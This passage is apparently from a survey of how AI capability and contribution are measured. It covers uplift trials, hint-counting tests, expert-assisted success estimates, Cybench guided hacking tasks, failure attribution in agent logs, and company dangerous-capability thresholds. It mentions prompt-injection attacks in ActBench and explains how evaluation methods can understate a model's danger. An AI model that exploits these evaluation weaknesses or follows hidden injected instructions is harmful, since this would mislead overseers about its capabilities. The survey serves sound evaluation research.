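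Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, replied that most of these studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results, measuring synergy in standard deviations, where zero means that the person and the AI together did as well as the better of the two alone. The estimate was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether it was right. But none of the studies assigned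 feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

More experience doesn't always make people rely on AI more. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people in the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants in the hacking contest also expected less of AI after using it. If the models really were giving poor advice, these users had learned to judge them more accurately. Reporting a trial's results by session can show whether people were still improving when it ended. If they were, the trial's average understates what practised users could do.

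### Comparing two systems in one trial

A trial doesn't need a group without AI to show which of two systems, A or C, helps people more. The difference in uplift is (people with A − people alone) − (people with C − people alone), so the score for people alone cancels. The participants act as a reference partner if they are randomly assigned to the systems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a study in which U was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures use the same comparison group, people with Opus scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet, whatever that group's score was.

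These trials are difficult because they need many people. Suppose novices succeed 17% of the time with one system and 22% with another, and each person contributes one success or failure. A trial would need nearly 1,000 people per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. Giving each person several tasks reduces this number, but by less than it would if each person's results were independent, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next.

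Hong and colleagues' trial involved 153 people and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. It argues that adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited. That is true if all participants use the same set of models, but measuring each model separately requires more people or more tasks per person.

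## Tests that count how much help a system needed

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people. Testers can also reverse the roles in a help test, where the AI system does the task and a person helps when it gets stuck. They let the system continue until it succeeds and report how much help it needed. In most evaluations, as METR describes them, testers instead fix how much each agent may spend and report its score.

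A test that counts how much help a system needed can distinguish between two systems that both fail a task on their own. An ordinary test would score both zero, even if one needed a single hint and the other needed most of the solution.

### Hints for schoolchildren

Psychologists call this approach *dynamic assessment*. Campione and Brown (1985) described an early version in *Dynamic assessment*. A child who gives a wrong answer gets a prewritten hint, then a more explicit one if the next answer is also wrong. The hints run from general advice on tackling the problem to concrete help with a step, as *Process Assessment in Dynamic Testing Using Electronic Tangibles* explains. The score is the number of hints the child needed.

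Campione's group wanted to predict how much children would learn between a test before teaching and one after it. Feng and Heffernan report in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* that scores from the test with hints had a correlation of 0.60 with these gains, compared with 0.45 for unaided scores. Squaring the correlations shows that the hint scores accounted for 36% of the variation in the gains and the unaided scores for 20%.

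Giving hints takes time that a tester could use for more questions. To see whether the hints are worth that time, Feng and Heffernan used records from an online mathematics tutor that splits a problem into smaller questions when a student gets it wrong. They predicted 1,392 students' state test scores from 40 minutes of work, with or without the information about help. With help included, 40 minutes covered 11 problems instead of 22 in the first school year, and 13 instead of 31 in the second. The predictions that included help still explained more of the variation in test scores, 24.0% against 17.4% in the first year and 42.6% against 37.7% in the second.

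The advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Feng and Heffernan predicted the scores of students they had left out of the calculation, adding the information about help reduced the average error only from 9.01 points to 8.70, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). That information also included how many of the smaller questions students got right, so hint counts weren't the only source of the improvement. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* treats as an open question whether knowing how much support a student needed improves predictions of later results.

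A child's hint score partly reflects how quickly the child learns from teaching. An AI model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so its score reflects how far it is from solving the task and how well it uses what it has just read. Testers can also check this score by running the same model many times without help and counting its successes.

### Converting help into a success rate

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate a model's unaided success rate from the help it needed. Ordinary testing works badly when successes are rare. If a model solves a task once in 400 runs on average, there is a 78% chance that 100 runs will show no success.

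In the "expert best-of-N" method, the model produces N attempts at each step, and a human expert picks one to continue from. The testers measure the choice in *bits*, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

In a simplified version, picking one of four equally likely attempts counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two such choices total 4 bits, which implies an unaided success rate of 1/2⁴, or 1/16. That rate is correct if exactly one of the four attempts would work at each step, because a model choosing at random would then succeed with probability 1/4 × 1/4.

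The actual method sorts the attempts by the probability the model assigns them, highest first, and the expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. Taking the i-th attempt counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.58 and the fourth as 4.32. The estimated success rate is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert takes the second attempt at one step and the first at the next, the estimate is 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12.

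Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked these estimates on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes solve. They ran each task 100 times without help to find the real success rate, and three times with an expert's help. They also tested Phuong and colleagues' milestone method, which splits a task into parts, starts the model on each part with the earlier parts already done, and multiplies the success rates.

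*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a longer post by the same researchers, presents their own method, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many attempts make progress and continues from the best one. If 5 of 10 attempts make progress at one step and 1 of 10 at the next, the estimate is roughly 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The next table gives the results for five of the tasks and the average for all ten.

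| Task | Solved without help | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average of all ten | 58% | 44% | 3% | 41% |

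Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and including the failed guided runs, which Højmark and colleagues left out, would have lowered the averages further. It also failed to rank the tasks by difficulty. The rank correlation between its estimates and the real success rates was 0.06, compared with 0.77 for the Expert Completion Ratio.

### Why the estimates were too low

The formula adds at least one bit for each step, even if the model needs no help. The doubling task has eight steps, so taking the first attempt each time gives an estimated success rate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, even though the model almost always solves the task.

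Højmark and colleagues argue that no other way of converting bits into success rates would solve this. Suppose a model has to find a bug and then print "hello world". The extra step adds to the number of bits needed but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough trivial steps, an easy task will need as many bits as a hard one, so no formula based only on the number of bits can give the right success rate for both.

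The bias is much smaller for hard steps. Suppose each attempt at a step has the same independent chance of making progress, and the order of the attempts carries no information. If that chance is 1%, the formula's average estimate is 0.96%. If the chance is 50%, the average estimate is 31%, and if it is 90%, the average estimate is 47%.

Phuong and colleagues intended the method for parts of a task at which the model had never succeeded, so tasks that models often solve were a harsh test of it. The estimate was closest on the task that the model solved only 3% of the time, where it was about four times too low. But hard tasks also contain easy steps. If a task has one step with a 1% chance of success and nine that are almost certain, the real success rate is about 1% and the estimate is about 0.002%, roughly 500 times too low. In a safety test, such an underestimate makes a dangerous system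 look harmless.

The milestone method has a different problem. It counts only solutions that pass through the planned milestones. In one task, for example, the testers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. For seven of the ten tasks, the real success rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval.

The Expert Completion Ratio is the better of the two methods that use a live expert, but its estimates were too low for eight of the ten tasks. It assumes that an attempt that makes no progress never leads to a solution later, but models can recover from mistakes. The researchers advise against using any of these methods for critical decisions and trust only the plain count of successes in full runs.

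### Benchmarks with guiding questions

Some benchmarks have help built in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, in which a player exploits a flaw in a program to find a secret string called the "flag". An agent can attempt each task without guidance or answer a series of smaller questions first.

In one task the agent has to get past a login page that requires one-time passwords. The agent must answer questions about which file contains the account details, which file contains the flaw, which operator in that file is vulnerable, and what type of value gets past the check. In an example run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw. The next question included the name of the right file, so the agent learned the answer anyway and went on to find the flag. It scored 4/5 on the questions, but its score for the task with guidance was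 the same as if it had found the file itself.

The next table shows results for four of the eight models, each with one attempt per task. The models are long out of date, but the differences between the columns are still informative.

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
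| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Guidance helped only slightly. The eight models together solved 31 of 320 tasks without it and 35 with it. Four models improved, one stayed the same and three solved one task fewer, which could easily be luck. The step limits also differed, so the comparison mixes the effect of guidance with the effect of the limits. An agent without guidance had 15 steps to find the flag, while an agent with guidance had 5 steps for each question, including the last one, which asked for the flag.

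The share of questions a model answers correctly is a poor measure of how close it is to solving whole tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions correctly but solved fewer tasks than GPT-4o in both modes.

Guidance made more difference when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an interactive terminal and three attempts. It solved 20.0% of tasks without guidance and 27.5% with it. The hardest task it solved without guidance had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the hardest it solved with guidance had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. This suggests that for some tasks the agent lacked only an idea that a helper could supply, though it doesn't show that the agent matched the human team, which had no guiding questions.

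### Whether two hints are equal

Counting hints treats them all as equally valuable. If the hints come in a fixed order, a system that needs four requires more help than one that needs two, but not necessarily twice as much.

Testers can measure how much each hint helps a model by running the task many times from a fresh start with no hints, one hint and two hints. Suppose the model's success rate rises from 10% to 30% with the first hint and to 40% with the second. The first hint then raises the logit of the success rate by 1.35 and the second raises it by 0.44, about a third as much.

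The same hint can be worth more to one system than to another. Naming the file that contains a flaw is no help to a model that has already found the file. Item response theory can include hints by adding a term:

log-odds of success = ability + hint effect − task difficulty

Testers can use this formula to put results with and without help on one scale if a hint has the same effect on every system. If the effect varies, the hint acts like a partner with pair effects, and a system that lacks exactly what the hint supplies will look better than it is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* dataset gives each model's results on each task with and without help, so testers can roughly check whether the effect varies, but estimating it precisely would take many more attempts.

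A hint's value also depends on when the helper gives it. A system that seems stuck may only need more time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If a helper had stepped in after 5 million tokens, the score might have included help that some models didn't need. Testers should decide in advance how much a system may spend before it gets a hint, and report that limit with the score.

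### How much depends on the helper

The helper's skill also affects the score. The longer post on expert best-of-N warns that the method's values depend heavily on the expert and are hard to reproduce. Suppose the first attempt at a step would work, but a less skilled expert overlooks this and picks the fourth. The estimate for that step falls from 1/2 to 1/20. Three such mistakes lower the estimate for the whole task by a factor of 1,000, even though the model produced the same attempts at those steps.

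The researchers found a similar effect with milestones. On the script task, the model succeeded 1% of the time when it had to pass every milestone. The estimate was 0.1% when the model started the second part from its own earlier solutions, all of which appeared to be poor, and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. Good work by a helper can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, and poor choices can make it look less capable.

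Hints written in advance make scores depend less on who is helping, because every system gets the same hints, as with a reference partner. But testers have to guess where systems will get stuck, and a system that takes an unexpected route may get useless hints. A live expert can respond to the actual difficulty, but testers then need to randomly assign several experts to repeated runs of each system. If one system's scores vary more between experts than between runs with the same expert, the difference shows how much the score depends on the expert.

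## Evidence from logs, transcripts and deployed systems

Most of the methods described so far require new runs of the team. Finished work often leaves a detailed record of who wrote, said or changed what, and reading that record takes far fewer resources than running the team again. But the record doesn't show what would have happened without a particular member, so estimating that member's marginal contribution requires a comparison from another source.

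### From a student's actions to a score

Assessment and Teaching of 21st Century Skills (ATC21S), an education research project, had pairs of students solve problems together on computers, which logged their actions and chat messages. *An Approach to Assessment of Collaborative Problem Solving* (Care and Griffin, 2022) describes how the researchers first defined the skill and hypothesized how strong and weak collaborators differ. They then designed tasks to produce traces of students' thinking that researchers could capture, code and score.

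Scoular and Care (2019), in *A Generalized Scoring Process to Measure Collaborative Problem Solving in Online Environments*, turned the scoring into a general procedure. Suppose two students at separate screens have to measure out four litres of water, and each controls a jar that the other can't see. The log has a row for every jar a student fills and every message a student sends. An analyst could get from these rows to a score in four steps:

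1. Choose a skill from the definition, such as finding out what the partner has.
2. Describe behaviour that would show this skill, such as asking the partner a question before moving any water.
3. Have a program search each student's log for the pattern, and record 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't.
4. Treat each pattern as a test question, and use item response theory to estimate how difficult the patterns are and how able the students are.

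An analyst can use the fitted model to find a bad pattern, such as one that strong students show less often than weak ones. The analyst can't use it to test whether asking a question helped the pair solve the problem, because the first two steps were already based on the assumption that it did.

A student's log also depends on the partner. Suppose student A asks a question first on 80% of tasks with a quiet partner, but on only 40% with a talkative one who explains everything unprompted. The two rates are 1.8 logits apart, and if the model has a single difficulty for this pattern, that gap will look like a change in A's ability. PISA avoided this problem by scripting the partners, but when the partners are real, each student needs to work with several of them.

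Hao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Considerations and a General Scoring Strategy*, drew on six years of studies at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, and demonstrated their scoring strategy on a prototype science test. Partners answer a question separately before discussing it by chat, and can then revise their answers. The first answers give each person a solo score that the partner can't have influenced, and the revisions show what changed after the discussion. If A goes from 4 correct answers to 6 and B from 3 to 6, B gained more, but that gain describes the pair rather than either member, as the weight in Halpin and Bergner's model does.

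### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Developers of AI agent teams read logs mainly to find out which agent to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this task "failure attribution" and introduces a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents. Software assembled most of the teams, but 58 of the logs come from a single team designed by hand.

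The correct answer for each log is the agent and step responsible for the "decisive error", the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labelled the logs in three rounds. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion. They judged what a correction would have changed by reading each log, without testing it experimentally.

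Language models did poorly at finding the same errors. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier partly because a log has fewer agents than steps. The logs average about 10 steps for the automatically assembled teams and 29 for the hand-designed one, so random guessing would find the right step at least 8% of the time.

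Later methods have improved on these results. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained for this task that beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. But steps remain much harder to identify than agents, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found for every method it compared. One variant it tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of the hand-designed team's logs and the right step in 19.0%.

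### When more than one agent is at fault

Some of the model answers counted as wrong may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently read 289 logs and mark every step that they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, there was about a 48% chance that any particular colleague had marked it too. If a model perfectly imitated one expert and was scored against another's marks, about half the steps it marked would therefore be counted as wrong.

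MP-Bench, a failure-attribution benchmark from In and colleagues, ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores how closely a model's ranking matches, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from hand-designed teams and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute failures.

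That is plausible, but MP-Bench differs from Who&When in its logs, its instructions to the experts and its scoring, so the better results don't show how much the single labels contributed to the problem. Experts also agree more when they have to choose one step. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.91 on one set of tasks, with about 29 steps per run, and 0.67 on programming tasks, with about 120 steps per run.

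Agreement on one step doesn't mean that only one agent was responsible. Suppose agent A invents a fact, and agent B, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. If either had done its job, the run would have succeeded. Different rules assign the blame differently from the same log. The definition in Who&When blames A, because A's error came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames B, because the team could still have recovered until B missed the error. Correcting one agent at a time would attribute the whole failure to each of them, while the Shapley value would split the blame equally.

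### What the log leaves out

A log of messages may not contain everything the agents saw. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably find the cause of the failure because the logs contain only what the agents wrote. An agent's wrong answer can look the same whether the agent misread a document or another part of the system gave it the wrong one.

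The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems. It records the input to every step, along with information about the task and the system's design. The next table shows how often an AI agent that searched these records correctly identified what caused each failure.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system information | 56% | 19% |
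| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the full record improved finding steps by 76%, which is about 13 percentage points. Rerunning steps added only 3 more points, or about seven of the 220 runs.

Even with the full record, the method often seems to identify the right agent for the wrong reason. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%, so in at least 35.6% of runs it paired the right agent with the wrong step. This could still help a developer who only wants to know which agent to inspect, but it is weak evidence about what that agent can or can't do.

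Early mistakes can be especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, accuracy in identifying the step with the decisive error was 8% when the error came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until another agent tries to carry it out, so if evaluators judge agents by such logs, planners may escape blame more often than the agents that follow their plans.

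### High scores without checking the run

One way to avoid relying on expert judgment is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. It keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). The experiment therefore shows which error caused each failure.

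A planted error can leave traces that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs with planted errors by an agent that plays text games. In nearly all of them, the record of the agent's reasoning stopped at the planted error. Choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time after reading the log.

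Models trained on these runs learned to depend on this flaw. They scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes Who&When Pro's single-agent runs from its tests because methods already get nearly all of them right. Given Xu and Gao's results, a near-perfect score on such runs doesn't prove that a method can find the cause of a failure.

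Planted errors can also change which method looks better. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that sees only the words of a single step, using a benchmark with both planted and natural errors. Each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found more of the planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), so the tie depends on the benchmark's mix of the two.

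### From blame to ability

Even if we knew exactly which agent caused each failure, we couldn't rank the agents by ability, because an agent that does more work has more chances to fail. In TraceElephant, agents that browse the web, handle files or edit code caused roughly half of the failures, and planners and coordinators caused 18% to 29%. Suppose that over 100 runs a browsing agent takes 2,000 steps and causes 50 failures, while a planner takes 200 steps and causes 20. The planner causes fewer failures in total but four times as many per step (10% against 2.5%). It may still be the more capable agent if its steps are harder.

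Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into a similar problem with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs that tests whether hidden malicious instructions lead to unsafe actions. The instructions reached the agent through a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks that they could classify, but also in 84.6% of all the classified tasks, so the first figure isn't evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for instructions in these responses as for instructions in local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

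Researchers need logs of successful runs for the same reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of agent teams which found that failures to verify work were also common in successful runs. If agents skip a check in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, the missing check is a poor explanation for most of the failures, but someone who reads only the failed runs will see it often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it, and that they should confirm the cause by continuing the run from a saved state with only the suspected part changed.

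To estimate ability from logs alone, an analyst would need successes as well as failures, several models in the same role, and a way to adjust for each job's difficulty. The models would also have to receive jobs more or less at random, because if a company sends its hardest problems to its best model, that model may have the worst record.

### How much of the code AI writes

Companies that use AI in their own work often report how much of the output it produces. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, nevertheless found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

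These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose programming takes 30% of a project's time, and AI then writes all the code five times as fast as people did. The project takes 76% as long as before (70% + 6%), which makes it 1.32 times as fast. If people also spend 15% of the original time checking the AI's code, the project takes 91% as long and is only 1.10 times as fast.

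The 88% figure doesn't measure AI's contribution either. A person who steers a change may supply the whole design or approve it with one word, and both count as human involvement. AI doesn't necessarily deserve all the credit for the other 12%, since a person may have decided that the change was worth making.

In a November interview, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He gave AI more credit than the October finding did, but the two statements could both be true, because AI can contribute to progress without accelerating it. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points a year, both before and after it starts using AI. If research has become harder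 and progress would otherwise have slowed to 7 points, AI contributes 3 points a year.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than help from AI. According to Decrypt, DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Separating AI's contribution from these factors would require an estimate of how fast the lab would have progressed with the same computing power and staff but without AI, or with last year's AI. Neither the steady trend nor Kavukcuoglu's remark provides that estimate.

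Shares of text and steps have the same weakness. In the running example, A's marginal contribution is 50 points and B's is 40, whether A writes 10% of the transcript or 90%. An agent can increase its share by writing more without adding anything useful, and it may need only one line to point out a fatal mistake. Counting accepted code changes excludes some of the padding but still doesn't account for what someone else would have written.

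### Credit in AI-assisted proofs

Mathematicians and computer scientists tend to describe who did what instead of counting lines. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the statement on his blog. The three researchers said their own part was verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

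A month earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published a paper that refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. One is about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

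Such statements are more informative than a share of the text. If people completely rewrite an AI's proof, a word count would give them all the credit, but the statement still records where the main idea came from. Khanna and colleagues claim little of the intellectual work, whereas Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved the result itself, so the published theorem is partly their own. Other researchers can give GPT-6.2 Astra the same problem to see how much help it needs, but they can't do this with an internal model.

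A credit statement still doesn't measure the model's marginal contribution, but the history of these problems helps in estimating it. The minimum spanning tree problem had been open for decades, which suggests that experts without AI were unlikely to solve it soon. Compared with that baseline, the model's marginal contribution was large. A company's code offers no such evidence, because its programmers could usually have written most of it themselves, only more slowly.

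The history gives much less evidence of what the people added. To measure that, someone would have to give the model the same problem without expert help and compare its output with the published paper. The result would depend on what counts as success. The experts' checking may add little if the goal is a correct proof and a computer can check it, but their simplifying may add a great deal if the goal is a proof that other researchers can understand and build on.

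Credit statements also come almost entirely from successes. A model that solves one famous problem and fails at 99 others can receive full credit in the resulting paper, just like a model that solves all 100. Estimating a model's mathematical ability would require a list of all the problems people gave it, including those on which it made no progress.

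## How well these methods fit dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached a threshold that its developer set in advance. If it has, the developer has to add safeguards, delay the release or stop further development. The wording of the threshold determines what testers have to measure, so it should also determine which method they use.

### What the thresholds require

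The next table sorts the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by the quantity a tester needs. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI still applied the existing cyber threshold to GPT-6 Astra in September.

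| Quantity | Company | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does alone | OpenAI (Critical) | With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets |
| | Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| | Google | It could do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams at about the same cost |
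| What it adds to people | Anthropic | It significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons |
| | Anthropic | It gives a well-funded team what the team would otherwise need from a world-leading weapons specialist |
| | OpenAI (High) | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| | Google | It gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
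| How far it speeds up a laboratory | Anthropic | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| | Google | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

Even the thresholds for what a system does alone assume a scaffold. OpenAI's cyber threshold, for example, refers to a "tool-augmented model". Some thresholds combine two quantities, how much a model helps a person and what it can do alone. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or one that completes the work by itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

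Companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its specialist threshold. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with last year's model and 18% with the new one. A trial that compares the two models would find an uplift of 3 percentage points, but OpenAI's threshold concerns the 13-point uplift over the tools of 2021.

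The laboratory thresholds are the hardest to connect to one model. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a laboratory's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would mean multiplying those resources by 81. Anthropic also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the change, rather than more staff or more computing power. A company can't solve that attribution problem from its logs. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so a model's own score would provide little information about it.

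The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets no capability thresholds of this kind, so developers choose which quantity to use. Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and agree to test models with about as much effort as misusers could realistically make. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under both EU and Californian law.

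### Two judgements about Claude and biology

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel ones. These judgements are compatible because the lower threshold, for known weapons, is about someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, while the higher one is about a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

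They also need different evidence. A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold without proving that it has. OpenAI did this in August, when it took precautions with Astra because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit to novices, so a cautious developer has little reason to relax. The added burden of caution is also modest here. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to at least its existing protections, known as ASL-3, at both thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

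Deciding that a model has not reached a threshold requires evidence that it lacks the capability. For novel weapons, the obvious experiment would give teams a harmless task of similar difficulty and compare those working alone, those with the model and those with a leading specialist. If the model raised the success rate as much as the specialist did, it would have replaced the specialist. But Anthropic estimates that such specialists number in the hundreds, so a large trial is unrealistic. With ten teams in each group and a success rate of about 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would be about ±44 percentage points.

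The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose a project has six stages and fails if any stage fails. If the model's help gives the team a 50% chance at each stage, the team succeeds 1.6% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds 53% of the time. A test that records only whether teams finish would show almost no successes and then a sudden jump. Scoring each stage separately would give an earlier warning.

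The threshold can also change. Anthropic revised the wording of its novel weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", so its judgements from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### Three views on what to test

Some evaluators would test every model in one standard setting. This makes results comparable between companies and over time, and outsiders can repeat the test. Using a standard scaffold also limits a conflict of interest. A developer that chooses its own scaffold and wants to release a model has a reason not to search very hard for one that would push the model over a threshold, and outsiders can't easily check how hard it searched. However, the standard setting may suit a model badly, as Terminus 2 did for Kimi-K2.6 in SWE-Test.

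OpenAI's framework instead calls for testing the strongest team available. Misusers choose their own tools, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Scaffolds also keep improving after the test, so OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But there is always a stronger partner. If the team includes a human expert, its success may show only what the expert can do, so testers also have to test the team without the model.

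The third view is that only uplift to realistic users matters, because in many scenarios a person has to do the harmful work. A high score by a model alone can exaggerate the danger if people can't use its answers. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial, for example, the models alone did better on one test than novices using them. The thresholds for novices also refer specifically to uplift. But trials are slow and expensive, and their volunteers may be less persistent than someone planning an attack.

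The right test depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold rules out human help, so a trial with novices would not show whether a model meets it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about people with basic training, who might fail at a task that a team of experts could complete with the same model.

The three approaches work best in sequence. A standard setting takes few resources, so it can be used on every new model to show the trend. Testing with the strongest team is the best way to rule out a danger, because if that team fails by a wide margin, weaker users will probably fail too. If the team succeeds and the threshold concerns ordinary users, an uplift trial can show whether those users would also succeed.

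### Elicitation and the best partner

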